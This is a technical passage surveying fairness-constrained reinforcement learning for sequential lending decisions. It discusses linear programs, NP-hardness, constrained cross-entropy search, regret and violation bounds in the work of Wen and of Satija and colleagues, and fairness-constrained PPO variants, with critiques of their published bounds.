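A more common obstacle is a rule that forbids the lender to use the group label, as anti-discrimination law may do for race or sex. The policy must then give the same approval probability to members of A and B with the same record $\tilde s$. In terms of the occupancy measure, this requires

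$$\lambda(A,\tilde s,1)\,\lambda(B,\tilde s,0)=\lambda(A,\tilde s,0)\,\lambda(B,\tilde s,1)$$

for every record, where 1 stands for a loan and 0 for a refusal. The condition multiplies unknowns together, so the problem is no longer a linear program.

Convexity fails in the earlier process in which borrowers who default permanently lose their good standing. Suppose again that the risk of default on each loan is 20 per cent in A and 40 per cent in B, and that the lender refuses everyone in poor standing. "Approve everyone in good standing" and "approve nobody" both ignore the group label. But the occupancy measure halfway between theirs comes from a policy that approves 26 per cent of A's applicants in good standing and 18 per cent of B's, so it uses the label. A lender could reach the same halfway point without using the label by tossing a coin once for each person and then always approving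 or always refusing that person. But the lender would have to remember the result of each toss, so its decisions could not be based only on the current record.

A policy that ignores the group label can sometimes do as well as one that uses it. In the lending example, every solution in the table approves everyone in the high state. Only members of B are ever in the low state, so the bank can follow these policies without knowing anyone's group.

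In general, however, finding the best policy that must ignore part of the state is NP-hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Stochastic Controller Optimization in POMDPs* (Vlassis, Littman and Barber, 2011) proves this for controllers that observe nothing and choose actions with the same probabilities at every step. It follows that finding the best randomised policy is also NP-hard for memoryless systems with partial observations. Hiding only a fixed group label is a special case, which could in principle be easier.

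The problem is no easier if the number of groups can grow, because it can then encode the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause in a logical formula. An example of a clause is "$v_1$ is true or $v_4$ is false or $v_7$ is true". In the encoding, each variable is a record, the two actions are "true" and "false", and each clause is a group. Members of a group pass through the records of the variables in their clause until an action satisfies the clause. They then receive a reward with a discounted value of 1 and nothing afterwards.

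A policy that does not observe the group label has to treat a variable the same way in every clause. It can therefore give every group a return of 1 only if the formula can be satisfied. (If a randomised policy does this, every assignment it might draw satisfies the formula.) A policy that gives every group a return of 1 also meets exact parity, so finding the best fair policy without the label is at least as hard as deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. This argument needs one group per clause and different transitions for each group, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard for two groups.

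A shared budget causes a different difficulty when it strictly limits the total number of loans. If a bank can never make more than 100 loans in a year, whether it can lend to one person depends on how many others it has approved. A limit on the average number of loans avoids this difficulty because it only adds one linear inequality. In the lending example, a limit of 0.6 loans per person per step, averaged with the discount weights, lowers the bank's return under exact parity from 0.35 to 0.21, and both groups get a return of 0.6.

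Wen and colleagues handle joint decisions about $k$ people by combining their records into one state. For 20 people with ten possible records each, this gives $10^{20}$ joint states. They regard this growth as inevitable because the policy may use everyone's record in each decision. A large lender may not need such a general policy. In the episodic version, it can limit the expected number of approvals at each step and draw each person's decision independently. With 10,000 applicants, the standard deviation of the number of approvals is then at most 50, so setting the expected number a few hundred below the true limit would almost always keep the actual number within it.

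Finally, the program needs a finite number of states, but the credit records in Wen and colleagues' loan process can grow without limit. With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, steps after the first 44 carry less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so ignoring them changes each group's normalised return by less than 0.01 when a loan is worth 1. A person with a given starting record can accumulate 16,215 different combinations of repayments, defaults and refusals in 44 steps, which a linear program can handle. The approach becomes impractical when a record contains many separate measurements, such as income, debt and employment history, because each one multiplies the number of combinations.

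### Searching by simulation

For problems that the linear program cannot handle, Wen and colleagues use the constrained cross-entropy method, which Wen and Topcu introduced in 2018. It requires only a simulator that can run a policy and record the lender's profit and each group's return. The policy can have any form that a list of parameters $\theta$ describes, so leaving out the group label is easy.

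The method keeps a probability distribution over $\theta$, in practice a Gaussian, and gradually concentrates it on good policies:

1. Draw $n$ parameter lists from the current distribution, each of which defines a policy.
2. Simulate each policy $m$ times for $T$ steps, and estimate its profit and the gap between the groups' returns.
3. Count a policy as fair if its estimated gap is at most $(1-\sigma)\epsilon$. The margin $\sigma$, between 0 and 1/2, allows for errors in the estimates.
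4. If at least $n'$ policies are fair, keep the $n'$ most profitable of them. Otherwise, keep the $n'$ policies with the smallest gaps, whatever their profit.
5. Move the distribution towards the policies kept, giving more weight to the profitable ones. A smoothing factor $\alpha$ limits how far it moves.
6. After a fixed number of rounds, draw one policy from the final distribution and check its estimated gap. Return it if it passes, and otherwise return nothing.

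Suppose $n=100$, $n'=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.2$, so a policy counts as fair if its estimated gap is at most 0.08. If 30 policies pass, the method keeps the ten most profitable of them. If only four pass, it keeps the ten with the smallest gaps, including six that fail. The search therefore selects for fairness first, then for profit once enough policies are fair.

Moving a Gaussian means adjusting its mean and spread to match the weighted average and spread of the policies kept. The weights are proportional to profit, so they make sense only if profits are positive. A lender whose policies may lose money would first have to add a constant to its rewards.

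Wen and colleagues prove that if $m$ and $T$ are large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy that passes the final check has a true fairness gap of at most $\epsilon$. Each group's estimated return has one error from stopping the simulation after $T$ steps and another from averaging only $m$ runs. If each error is at most $\sigma\epsilon/4$, each group's estimate is within $\sigma\epsilon/2$ of the truth. The true gap can then exceed the estimated gap by at most $\sigma\epsilon$, which is the margin that the check leaves.

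The simulation length in the published theorem is too short, however. The theorem requires

$$T\ge\log\frac{4\rho_{\max}}{\sigma^2\epsilon(1-\gamma)},$$

where $\rho_{\max}$ is the largest individual reward. With $\rho_{\max}=1$, $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.5$, eight steps would satisfy this, although 43 per cent of the discounted weight lies beyond the eighth step. The bound omits a factor of $1/\log(1/\gamma)$, which accounts for how slowly the discount weights shrink. For the stopping error to be as small as the proof needs, a simulation of normalised returns has to run for 42 steps. The published condition on $m$ is also too weak. With $\delta=0.05$ and individual rewards between 0 and 1, the standard inequality used in the proof requires about 14,000 runs for each group.

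The guarantee doesn't cover profit. The problem may not be convex in $\theta$, so the search can settle on a local optimum. In the lending example with a single approval rate $c$, a distribution concentrated near $c=0$ would mostly produce policies that lose money, and the most profitable would be those that lend least. The search could then converge on refusing everyone. This policy passes any fairness check, but it forgoes the whole profit of 0.35. A wider starting distribution makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. The method can also fail to return a policy even though a fair one exists.

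### The loan simulation

Wen and colleagues tested the method on their loan process, in which a credit record consists of weights for repayments and defaults. They estimated the initial records from American FICO credit scores, treating white applicants as the majority and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together as the minority. Minority applicants make up 29 per cent of the simulated population. Under the fitted starting distributions, the average chance of repayment is about 76 per cent for the majority and 50 per cent for the minority.

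Before the bank starts choosing whom to lend to, the simulation gives each majority applicant ten loans and each minority applicant seven, to represent the shorter credit histories of minorities. The bank is slightly risk-averse, so it is more reluctant to lend when a short history leaves repayment uncertain. A refusal adds 0.1 to the default weight in the applicant's record, a tenth of what an actual default adds.

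Wen and colleagues set the tolerance to 0.1 and compared their method with three others. The race-blind lender maximises profit without a fairness constraint. It doesn't need race because, in the model, the credit record already contains everything that predicts repayment.

The "optimistic" lender maximises long-run profit but applies the fairness constraint as if decisions never changed anyone's record, so it equalises approval rates over the applicants' initial records. The "conservative" lender requires parity for every possible distribution of records. When individual reward depends only on whether a person gets a loan, it can only do this by approving everyone at the same rate, whatever their record or group.

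| | Bank's reward, demographic parity | Gap | Bank's reward, equality of opportunity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race-blind | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Optimistic | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Constrained cross-entropy | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Conservative | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Under demographic parity, the cross-entropy method removed about three quarters of the race-blind lender's gap and lowered the bank's reward by 0.03. Guaranteeing parity for every possible distribution of records lowered the reward much more, by 0.43. Under equality of opportunity, neither the cross-entropy method nor the optimistic one measurably lowered the reward. If the race-blind figure is close to the true unconstrained maximum, no fair policy could earn much more than 10.43, so getting stuck in a local optimum can have lowered the cross-entropy method's reward by at most about 0.03.

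The case for modelling the dynamics is weaker than Wen and colleagues suggest. The optimistic lender had already reduced the gap from 0.42 to 0.14, so taking account of changing records reduced it by only another 0.04. With tolerances of 0.05 and 0.025, the optimistic lender's gaps were 0.079 and 0.052. A bank that wanted a gap below 0.1 could have ignored the dynamics in its constraint and set a stricter tolerance of 0.05, although it could not have known in advance how much stricter to be.

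Ignoring the dynamics can also make a constraint needlessly strict. In the lending example with a tolerance of 0.2, an optimistic bank would approve everyone in A and 80 per cent of applicants in the low state, because it looks only at approval rates among people in their initial states. The true gap would be 0.02 and the profit 0.354, but the bank could earn 0.38 and still meet the tolerance.

It is hard to judge how large the reward differences in the loan simulation are. Under the published formula and parameters, which include an interest rate of 17.3 per cent and runs of 50 steps, a bank that made 50 loans of size 1 that were all repaid would earn at most 8.7. That is less than even the conservative lender's 10.00. One possible explanation is that a constant was added to the rewards to keep the weights in the search positive. Until the scale is clear, percentages such as "0.3 per cent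 of profit" mean little, and comparisons between the lenders are safer.

Wen and colleagues say they chose the interest rate of 17.3 per cent so that the bank profits from the average applicant. At that rate, however, a loan breaks even only if the chance of repayment is about 85 per cent, and the fitted average for the whole population is about 68 per cent.

Wen and colleagues also ran the linear program on a version of the loan process with finitely many records. With a tolerance of 0.01, the constraint reduced the gap from 0.26 to 0.01 and the bank's reward from 0.69 to 0.68. They didn't compare the program with the cross-entropy method on the same problem, so the results don't directly show how far the search ended from the best fair policy.

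Wen and colleagues set four parameters by hand: the bank's aversion to risk, the harm from a refusal, and the number of initial loans for each of the two groups. The harm from a refusal matters most for the comparison with the optimistic lender, because it determines how much a refusal changes an applicant's later prospects. It cannot be estimated from FICO scores taken at a single point in time. They note that estimating such parameters would require data that follow people over time.

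## Learning fairly when the dynamics are unknown

A lender without records that follow people over time has to learn how loans affect borrowers by making loans, and it may treat a group unfairly before it has enough data to notice. In the earlier example, borrowers who default permanently lose their good standing, each loan in group A carries a 20 per cent risk of default, and $\gamma = 0.9$. If the lender approves everyone in good standing, the gap between the groups is 0.09 when the risk in group B is 30 per cent and 0.14 when it is 40 per cent. With a tolerance of 0.1, the rule is therefore fair at 30 per cent but unfair at 40 per cent. If the lender made first loans to twenty members of B, about six would default at the lower risk and eight at the higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

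Most of the theory divides learning into episodes. In each episode a new person arrives, the learner applies some policy $\pi_k$ for $H$ steps, and then it may revise the policy. Its regret over $K$ episodes is the total return it has lost compared with the optimal fair policy $\pi^*$:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(R^{\pi^*}-R^{\pi_k}\right).$$

Regret is called sublinear if it grows more slowly than $K$, which means the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. A learner can lower its regret by being unfair, so a bound on regret is only informative alongside a bound on violations of the fairness constraint. For example, the bank that lent to all of A and none of B earned 0.5, against 0.35 for the best exactly fair policy, so its regret would be negative and would keep falling.

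### Three guarantees about violations

The strictest guarantee is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy in every episode has a gap of at most $\epsilon$. A weaker one bounds the total violation,

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\left(0,\;\left|G_A^{\pi_k}-G_B^{\pi_k}\right|-\epsilon\right),$$

and requires it to grow more slowly than $K$. Early policies may then be unfair, but the average violation has to fade. The weakest guarantee bounds only the signed total,

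$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(G_A^{\pi_k}-G_B^{\pi_k}-\epsilon\right),$$

together with the same sum with A and B swapped. Here an episode that favours B cancels one that favours A.

Signed totals matter because a common method of learning under constraints produces this kind of cancellation. The learner applies a penalty for each unit by which A's return exceeds B's, raising the penalty while A is ahead and lowering it while B is ahead. In the process of Wen and colleagues, the majority's return is always 1/2 and the minority's return equals the probability of action 1. Suppose the decision-maker earns 1 by choosing action 0. The best response is then always to choose action 0 while the penalty is below 1, which gives the minority nothing, and always to choose action 1 once the penalty is above 1, which gives the minority 1. The learner can switch back and forth between these two policies forever.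 Its signed totals stay low, but every policy it uses has a gap of 1/2. With a tolerance of 0.1, the total violation after 1,000 episodes is 400.

Drawing one of the past policies at random for each new person would be fair in expectation. This helps people who arrive after training, but not those who arrived during it, each of whom was subject to one of the two extreme policies.

Deng and colleagues prove a bound of the middle kind for parity at every step. The violation shrinks like $k^{-1/3}$, so the total grows like $K^{2/3}$. In the two main results on return parity, the goal is to have no violations at all.

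### Explore first, then commit

Wen and colleagues split learning into two phases. They assume that the learner knows the rewards and the starting distribution but not the transition probabilities, and that the individual reward depends only on the action, so a policy that chooses every action with equal probability in every state is exactly fair. The learner uses this policy for $N_0$ of its $N$ episodes and estimates each transition probability by counting:

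$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{\text{number of moves from } s \text{ to } s' \text{ after } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ was taken in } s}.$$

It then solves the constrained problem as if $\hat P$ were the truth and keeps the resulting policy for all the remaining episodes.

Estimation errors could make a policy look fairer than it is, so the learner chooses only among policies with an estimated gap of at most $\epsilon/2$. If the estimated gap of every policy is within $\epsilon/4$ of its true gap, the chosen policy has a true gap of at most $3\epsilon/4$. So with high probability, no episode in either phase violates the constraint.

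How long to explore depends on the accuracy $\tilde\epsilon$ that the estimates should reach. Exploration takes a number of episodes proportional to $1/\tilde\epsilon^2$, each at a roughly constant loss, and every later episode loses an amount proportional to $\tilde\epsilon$. Up to constants, the regret is

$$\frac{1}{\tilde\epsilon^{2}}+N\tilde\epsilon.$$

Setting $\tilde\epsilon=N^{-1/3}$ balances the two terms, and both become $N^{2/3}$. The exponent that Wen and colleagues print for this choice is $-2/3$, which must be a slip, since exploration would then need $N^{4/3}$ episodes, or 100 million out of a total of one million. Their theorem gives a regret of

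$$O\!\left(\left(N^{2/3}+\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\right)\log\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The second term is there because the estimates must be accurate enough to guarantee fairness even when $N$ is small.

The learner also has to see everything it might later do. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest share of time that the exploring policy spends on any pair of state and action. The prescribed length of exploration is

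$$N_0=\frac{128\,H^4|S|^2R_{\max}^2\log\left(2|S|^2|A|/\delta\right)}{\lambda_0^2\,\tilde\epsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. Wen and colleagues argue that $\lambda_0$ is positive without loss of generality, because one can delete states that nobody can reach. Positive can still mean tiny. If people reach a certain credit record only after ten approvals in a row, a lender that approves half of all applications will see that record in fewer than one run in a thousand, and $N_0$ grows with the square of $1/\lambda_0$. The lender also can't compute $N_0$ without a lower bound on $\lambda_0$, which depends on the very transition probabilities it is trying to learn.

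The theorem shows how regret grows, but it is almost no use for estimating how many applicants a real lender would need, even in favourable conditions. Suppose there are two groups with ten possible credit records each, two actions, five steps, rewards of at most 1, $\delta=0.05$ and an accuracy of 0.1. If exploration covers all 40 state-action pairs equally, $N_0$ is about 50 trillion episodes.

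A less obvious weakness is that Wen and colleagues measure regret against the best policy with a true gap of at most $\epsilon/4$, although the learner may use a gap of up to $\epsilon$. Suppose the bank's best profit at tolerance $\epsilon$ is $0.35+0.15\,\epsilon$, as in the earlier lending example. With $\epsilon=0.2$, the best fair policy earns 0.38. The learner limits the estimated gap to 0.1, so with perfect estimates it would settle at 0.365. The policy it is compared with earns 0.3575. The learner therefore earns more than its benchmark but about 4 per cent less than the best fair policy in every episode, so its regret against the best fair policy grows in proportion to $N$.

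This looks fixable. The safety margin stays at $\epsilon/2$ however accurate the estimates become, but it only needs to be as large as the estimation error. Because the best achievable profit is concave in the tolerance, a margin that shrinks like $N^{-1/3}$ would reduce total profit by at most an amount proportional to $N^{2/3}$, which leaves the rate unchanged.

### Overestimating one group and underestimating the other

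Satija and colleagues object that the method of Wen and colleagues updates its policy only once, and that uniform exploration isn't fair in general. When the individual reward depends on the state, every exploratory episode may violate the fairness constraint. Their algorithm revises its policy throughout learning and doesn't need uniform exploration, but it does need a starting policy $\pi_0$ with a gap of at most a known $\epsilon_0 < \epsilon$. The algorithm is also given each group's starting distribution, but it has to estimate both the rewards and the transitions.

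In each episode $k$ it does the following.

1. It updates its estimates of the transitions, the individual rewards and the decision-maker's rewards from everything seen so far.
2. For each group, record, action and step, it computes an error margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of visits $n$:
$$\beta=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{4|Z|^2|\tilde S|^2|A|HK}{\delta}}.$$
Here $|Z|$ is the number of groups and $|\tilde S|$ the number of records.
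3. It forms a high and a low version of each individual reward by adding and subtracting $(1+|Z||\tilde S|H)\beta$. The 1 covers the error in the reward, and the much larger second part covers errors in the transition probabilities, which can affect everything that happens later in the episode.
4. It checks the starting policy with these figures. If, for any two groups, the high return of one exceeds the low return of the other by more than $(\epsilon+\epsilon_0)/2$, the data are still too thin, and it uses $\pi_0$ for this episode.
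5. Otherwise it considers every policy for which the high return of each group exceeds the low return of each other group by at most $\epsilon$. Among these it picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of the decision-maker's return, which a linear program can find.

Suppose the tolerance is 0.2 and a policy has estimated returns of 0.60 for A and 0.55 for B. With a margin of 0.05 on each return, the worst case is 0.65 for A and 0.50 for B, a gap of 0.15, so the learner may use the policy. With a margin of 0.1, the worst case is 0.70 and 0.45, a gap of 0.25, so the learner can't use the policy until it has more data.

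Many learning algorithms are optimistic, picking whichever policy looks best under the most favourable model that fits the data. This would not catch a large gap between groups' returns, because the most favourable model would be one in which the gap is small. Methods for ordinary constrained problems avoid this by using a pessimistic estimate of the single constrained quantity, as Liu, Zhou and colleagues do in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (2021), from which Satija and colleagues take much of their proof. But a gap depends on two returns, and underestimating both would hide it just as well as overestimating both.

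If all the true values lie within the margins, each group's true return lies between its low and high versions, so any policy that passes the check has a true gap of at most $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the margins hold for all episodes at once, so the learner never violates the constraint for any pair of groups in any episode.

Regret is harder to control, because the optimal fair policy often has a gap of exactly $\epsilon$ and therefore fails the check as long as any uncertainty remains. The proof deals with this by mixing. Consider a policy that follows $\pi^*$ with probability $x$ and $\pi_0$ otherwise. If uncertainty adds $\Delta$ to the apparent gap of $\pi^*$, such a mixture passes whenever

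$$x\le\frac{\epsilon-\epsilon_0}{\epsilon-\epsilon_0+2\Delta}.$$

With $\Delta=0.1$, the learner could follow the best policy half the time if the slack $\epsilon-\epsilon_0$ were 0.2, but only 9 per cent of the time if it were 0.02. As data accumulate, $\Delta$ shrinks and $x$ approaches 1. The learner adds a bonus to the estimated profit of rarely tried actions to make up for the policies it can't yet use. This bonus is larger when the slack is smaller.

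The resulting regret is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{H^3\sqrt{|Z|^3|\tilde S|^3|A|K}}{\epsilon-\epsilon_0}+\frac{H^5|Z|^5|\tilde S|^3|A|}{\min\{\epsilon-\epsilon_0,\,(\epsilon-\epsilon_0)^2\}}\right),$$

where the tilde means that the expression leaves out logarithmic factors. The first term is the price of working with estimates. The second doesn't grow with $K$ except through logarithms, and it mainly reflects the episodes in which the learner has to fall back on $\pi_0$. Cutting a slack below 1 to a tenth makes the first term ten times larger and the second a hundred times larger.

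The bound grows with $\sqrt K$, which improves on $N^{2/3}$, and the comparison policy is the true optimal fair policy, with no stricter tolerance. But the bound is large. For ten credit records, two groups, two actions, five steps and a slack of 0.11, it exceeds the largest possible loss until the learner has seen more than five billion applicants, even with every hidden constant and logarithm set to 1.

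The regret proof is one of two parts of the theory that need repair. It handles each pair of groups separately and assumes the learner's policy is the most profitable one for that pair. This is true with two groups, but with three or more the learner maximises profit over all groups, and a mixture that passes the check for one pair may fail it for another. Choosing a single $x$ small enough for every pair should fix this, but would make the bonus larger. The proof that no violation occurs doesn't rely on this step.

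The other problem arises when groups differ in size. In an appendix, Satija and colleagues multiply each group's return by its share of the population before comparing the groups. This equalises group totals rather than averages. If A makes up 90 per cent of applicants and everyone gets five loans, the figures are 4.5 for A and 0.5 for B, so a policy that treats everybody identically has a gap of 4. The fairness proof doesn't need this change, because its error margins hold for each group separately. One can weight the lender's profit by group size without changing the constraint. Unequal group sizes would then only slow learning, since members of the smaller group arrive less often.

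### How the algorithm did in simulation

Satija and colleagues compared their algorithm with a learner that starts with the same fair policy, then solves the linear program as if its current estimates were exact. One test was RiverSwim, a standard exploration problem in which a swimmer in a row of seven positions can move left easily or right against a current. The reward per step is 0.01 at the leftmost position, 0.1 in the middle and 1 at the rightmost. One of the two groups faces more random movement and nearly always starts one position further back. Without a fairness constraint, the best policies give the groups returns of 0.42 and 3.19 over ten steps. The starting policy, which rarely gets past the middle, had a gap of 0.1 between the groups' returns, and the tolerance was 1.1.

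In 20,000 episodes, the cautious algorithm used an unfair policy 3 times and the trusting learner about 2,500 times. The cautious algorithm left its starting policy after about 200 episodes and soon found the large reward on the right. The trusting learner had no incentive to explore and didn't find that reward for most of the run. It then broke the constraint repeatedly because it had too little information about that part of the river.

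In the lending simulation, the result for regret was reversed. Applicants could apply five times, and the starting policy approved everyone. The trusting learner had very low regret but many violations, while the cautious learner had almost no violations and sublinear regret. This held whether the disadvantaged group made up 10, 50 or 90 per cent of applicants. Under a policy that approves everyone, the lender already sees what happens after a loan for every applicant record it encounters, so deliberate exploration can add less.

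These experiments don't test the theorem, because Satija and colleagues multiplied the error margins by 0.0003 in RiverSwim and by 0.0005 in lending. They report that with the original margins, the algorithm would need millions of episodes before it first left the starting policy. After 100 visits to a position, the original RiverSwim margin on each step's reward is about 66, although no reward exceeds 1. To pass the check in step 4, the margin has to fall to about 0.025, which takes some 700 million visits to each common position and action. The margin is larger than necessary because the formula allows for errors about moving into the other group, which never happens, but removing that allowance would only halve the margin.

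With the scaled margins, the proof of zero violations no longer applies, and the three violations all came just after the learner left its starting policy. Satija and colleagues note that the share of unfair episodes stayed below $\delta=0.1$, but the theorem gives a much stronger guarantee, that with probability 0.9 no episode in the entire run is unfair. They also tuned the scale, and they computed the fair starting policy for RiverSwim from the true transition probabilities, which the learner is assumed not to know. The simulations do support the claim that modest error margins prevent most of the violations that a learner commits when it treats its estimates as exact.

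### Where a fair starting policy comes from

No algorithm can rule out violations without some prior knowledge of this kind. Suppose the majority's return is always 0.5. Action 0 gives members of the minority a return of 0, and action 1 gives them either 0.5 or 1, but the learner doesn't know which. Let the tolerance be 0.1. If action 1 is worth 1, fairness requires choosing it with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If it is worth 0.5, the probability must be at least 0.8. Each case has an exactly fair policy, but no policy is fair in both, so any policy the learner uses in its first episode could violate the constraint. To guarantee fairness from the first episode, the learner needs a policy that is fair under every set of dynamics it considers possible.

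When individual reward depends only on the action, approving everyone at the same rate is such a policy, and it gives the learner the entire tolerance as slack. But it is fair only in the sense that it satisfies the constraint. In the credit-score model of Liu, Dean and colleagues, a loan to someone with a poor chance of repaying lowers that person's expected score, and a lender that explores by approving everyone makes many such loans.

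Refusing everyone is just as fair and avoids those losses, though refusals can also do harm. This policy would be useless for exploration in explore-then-commit, because it would produce no data on loans. The algorithm of Satija and colleagues could start from it. Their starting policy doesn't have to visit every state, because the algorithm only has to estimate that policy's own returns confidently before it tries others.

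Choosing $\pi_0$ is much harder when the individual reward is an outcome such as health, income or wealth. The obvious candidate is the organisation's current policy. Satija and colleagues suggest that a practitioner can use any existing policy they regard as fair and choose the tolerance to suit. But if the current policy has a gap of 0.3, the tolerance has to be above 0.3, so the policy determines the fairness standard it was supposed to meet.

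Knowing $\epsilon_0$ also requires data. If individual returns lie between 0 and 1, estimating the gap to within 0.02 with 95 per cent confidence takes about 22,000 people in each group, by a standard bound. A large bank may have records on that many people, but a clinic or a small college won't. Satija and colleagues propose extracting an approximately fair policy from data collected under a fair policy, but leave open how this would affect the guarantees.

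Requiring strict slack also excludes exact parity, because no $\epsilon_0$ lies below a tolerance of zero. A learner that must keep the gap at exactly zero can only use policies that are fair by construction, such as approving all groups at the same rate, because finite data can never establish that any other policy has zero gap. The same difficulty arises when some gap is unavoidable and the tolerance equals the smallest achievable gap.

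If we drop the assumption of a fair starting policy, we have to accept some unfair episodes. Satija and colleagues point out that the techniques in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) would still give sublinear regret, with a better dependence on episode length, but violations would only become rarer over time. I think this is the more honest guarantee to offer when no one has a credible fair policy to start from, because assuming one anyway would make the proof of zero violations depend on a number nobody has measured.

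### Several tasks, single decisions and whole populations

A bank that offers both mortgages and credit cards could satisfy parity on average by favouring one group for mortgages and the other for cards. Requiring parity in each task separately prevents this. In the same episodic setting, algorithms for this multi-task version achieve sublinear regret and, with high probability, no violations in any task. When the tasks have nothing in common, the result is close to that of running a separate learner for each and dividing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ among them. Each task then needs its own fair starting policy, so the guarantee for the whole bank fails if even one product has no past policy that was fair.

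Learning is far easier in a contextual bandit, where a person arrives with a record, the learner acts and sees a reward, and the decision does not affect later people. This is the case $H=1$, with no transitions to learn. If a loan counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the lender knows how records are distributed in each group, it can compute the gap of any policy exactly before trying it. Only the profit remains uncertain, so the lender can explore freely among the fair policies. In a longer process, the gap also depends on the unknown dynamics, because current loans affect who qualifies later.

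When the individual reward is an outcome that the learner has to observe, even a bandit requires some caution, but the number of observations needed is manageable. With ten records, two groups and two actions, about 1,500 observations of each of the 40 combinations are enough to estimate every average reward to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. This requires a total of about 60,000 people, provided the learner can try each combination equally often. Algorithms for fair contextual bandits can meet a range of fairness constraints with high probability while they learn. But a bandit model leaves out the delayed effects that made static rules harmful, so a guarantee of fairness in a bandit doesn't carry over to repeated lending.

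In episodic learning, every episode starts afresh, but real institutions often can't start over. If a lender's rule changes how many people in a group acquire a qualification or apply for loans, the lender can't reset the population and try another rule. Some algorithms can still learn unknown dynamics in this setting, with simultaneous high-probability bounds on total loss and total fairness violation. They can accept short-term losses to move the population towards a better equilibrium, which retraining a classifier on current data at each step isn't designed to do. Because the fairness guarantee bounds the total violation, it allows some unfairness early on. Unlike mistakes in an episodic process, these early mistakes can change the conditions for later applicants as well as affect the people they were made about.

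## Deep reinforcement learning methods for large state spaces

Algorithms that keep a separate estimate for every record become impractical when records are detailed. If a lender stores ten facts about each applicant, each with ten possible values, there are ten billion possible records, and the lender will never see most of them. A neural network can treat similar records similarly, so that data about one applicant inform decisions about others. The zero-violation algorithm for small problems can't generalize this way, because its error margins depend on how often it has visited each record. The constrained cross-entropy method can train a network, but Chi and colleagues argue that it does not scale to complex tasks as well as deep reinforcement learning, which uses gradients to improve the network.

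Most of the methods below modify proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that changes a policy in small steps. PPO uses the advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$, which measures how much better it is to take action $a$ in state $s$ and then follow policy $\pi$ than to follow $\pi$ from the start. It makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely, but removes the incentive for changes beyond a set limit. If the limit is 20 per cent, for example, raising an approval rate of 50 per cent beyond 60 per cent in one round does not improve the objective any further.

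### Limiting how far one group's return can move

Satija and colleagues give each group its own policy network and update one network at a time. Changing group A's policy doesn't affect group B's return, so the algorithm only has to predict how much A's return will change. The simplest prediction averages the new policy's advantage over the states that members of A visited under the old policy. This is slightly wrong because the new policy also changes which states they visit.

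Satija and colleagues bound the error by extending a result from constrained policy optimisation (CPO), a general method for reinforcement learning under constraints. For an update of group $i$ from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, their bound implies

$$\left|J_i^{\pi'}-J_i^{\pi}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_i^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_i^{\rho}(s,a)\right]\right|\le\frac{\sqrt{2\kappa}\;\gamma\,\xi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

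Here $J_i$ is the group's unnormalised return, $d_i^{\pi}$ is the discounted share of time its members spend in each state, and $A_i^\rho$ is the advantage measured in individual reward. $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much two distributions differ) between the old and new action probabilities, and $\xi$ is the largest absolute value of the new policy's average advantage in any state.

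Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, $\kappa=0.01$ and $\xi=0.1$. At $\gamma=0.9$, the bound on the prediction error is 1.3, and the largest possible return is 10. At $\gamma=0.99$, the bound is 140, which exceeds the largest possible return of 100, so it no longer rules out any error.

The update maximises the predicted gain for the decision-maker while keeping the predicted gap within the tolerance:

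$$\max_{\pi_i}\;\mathbb{E}\left[A_i^{r}(s,a)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\left|J_i-J_j+\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_i^{\rho}(s,a)\right]\right|\le\epsilon\;\text{ for every other group } j,$$

with the divergence again at most $\kappa$. This rule leaves out the error term, so even an exact solution can overshoot. Suppose the tolerance is 1 and the groups' returns are 6.0 and 5.2. The rule permits an update that should raise the first group's return by 0.2, but if the return actually rises by 0.5, the gap becomes 1.3.

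Solving this problem exactly is too expensive for a large network, so Satija and colleagues test two approximations. Both combine the decision-maker's advantage with the group's own, as $A^r-\nu A^\rho$. The multiplier $\nu$ is positive when the group has been too far ahead and negative when it has been too far behind. It is the difference $\nu_1-\nu_2$ of two numbers, which never fall below zero and change after each batch of data by

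$$\nu_1\leftarrow\nu_1+\alpha\,(J_i-J_j-\epsilon),\qquad \nu_2\leftarrow\nu_2+\alpha\,(J_j-J_i-\epsilon).$$

The Lagrangian version, Lagrangian-PPO, simply puts the combined advantage into PPO in place of the ordinary one. The projection version, FOC-PPO, first works out an ideal policy without asking whether the network can represent it,

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\left(\frac{A^r(s,a)-\nu A^\rho(s,a)}{\lambda}\right),$$

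and then trains the network to match it as closely as possible. A larger $\lambda$ keeps the new policy closer to the current one, $\pi_k$.

Satija and colleagues say that the projection version, FOC-PPO, has an approximate bound on its worst violation, and that whether the Lagrangian version, Lagrangian-PPO, has one is an open question. In practice the two methods are more similar than this suggests. The derivation assumes that the multipliers solve an optimisation problem at every update, but the implementation of FOC-PPO adjusts them with the same heuristic as Lagrangian-PPO.

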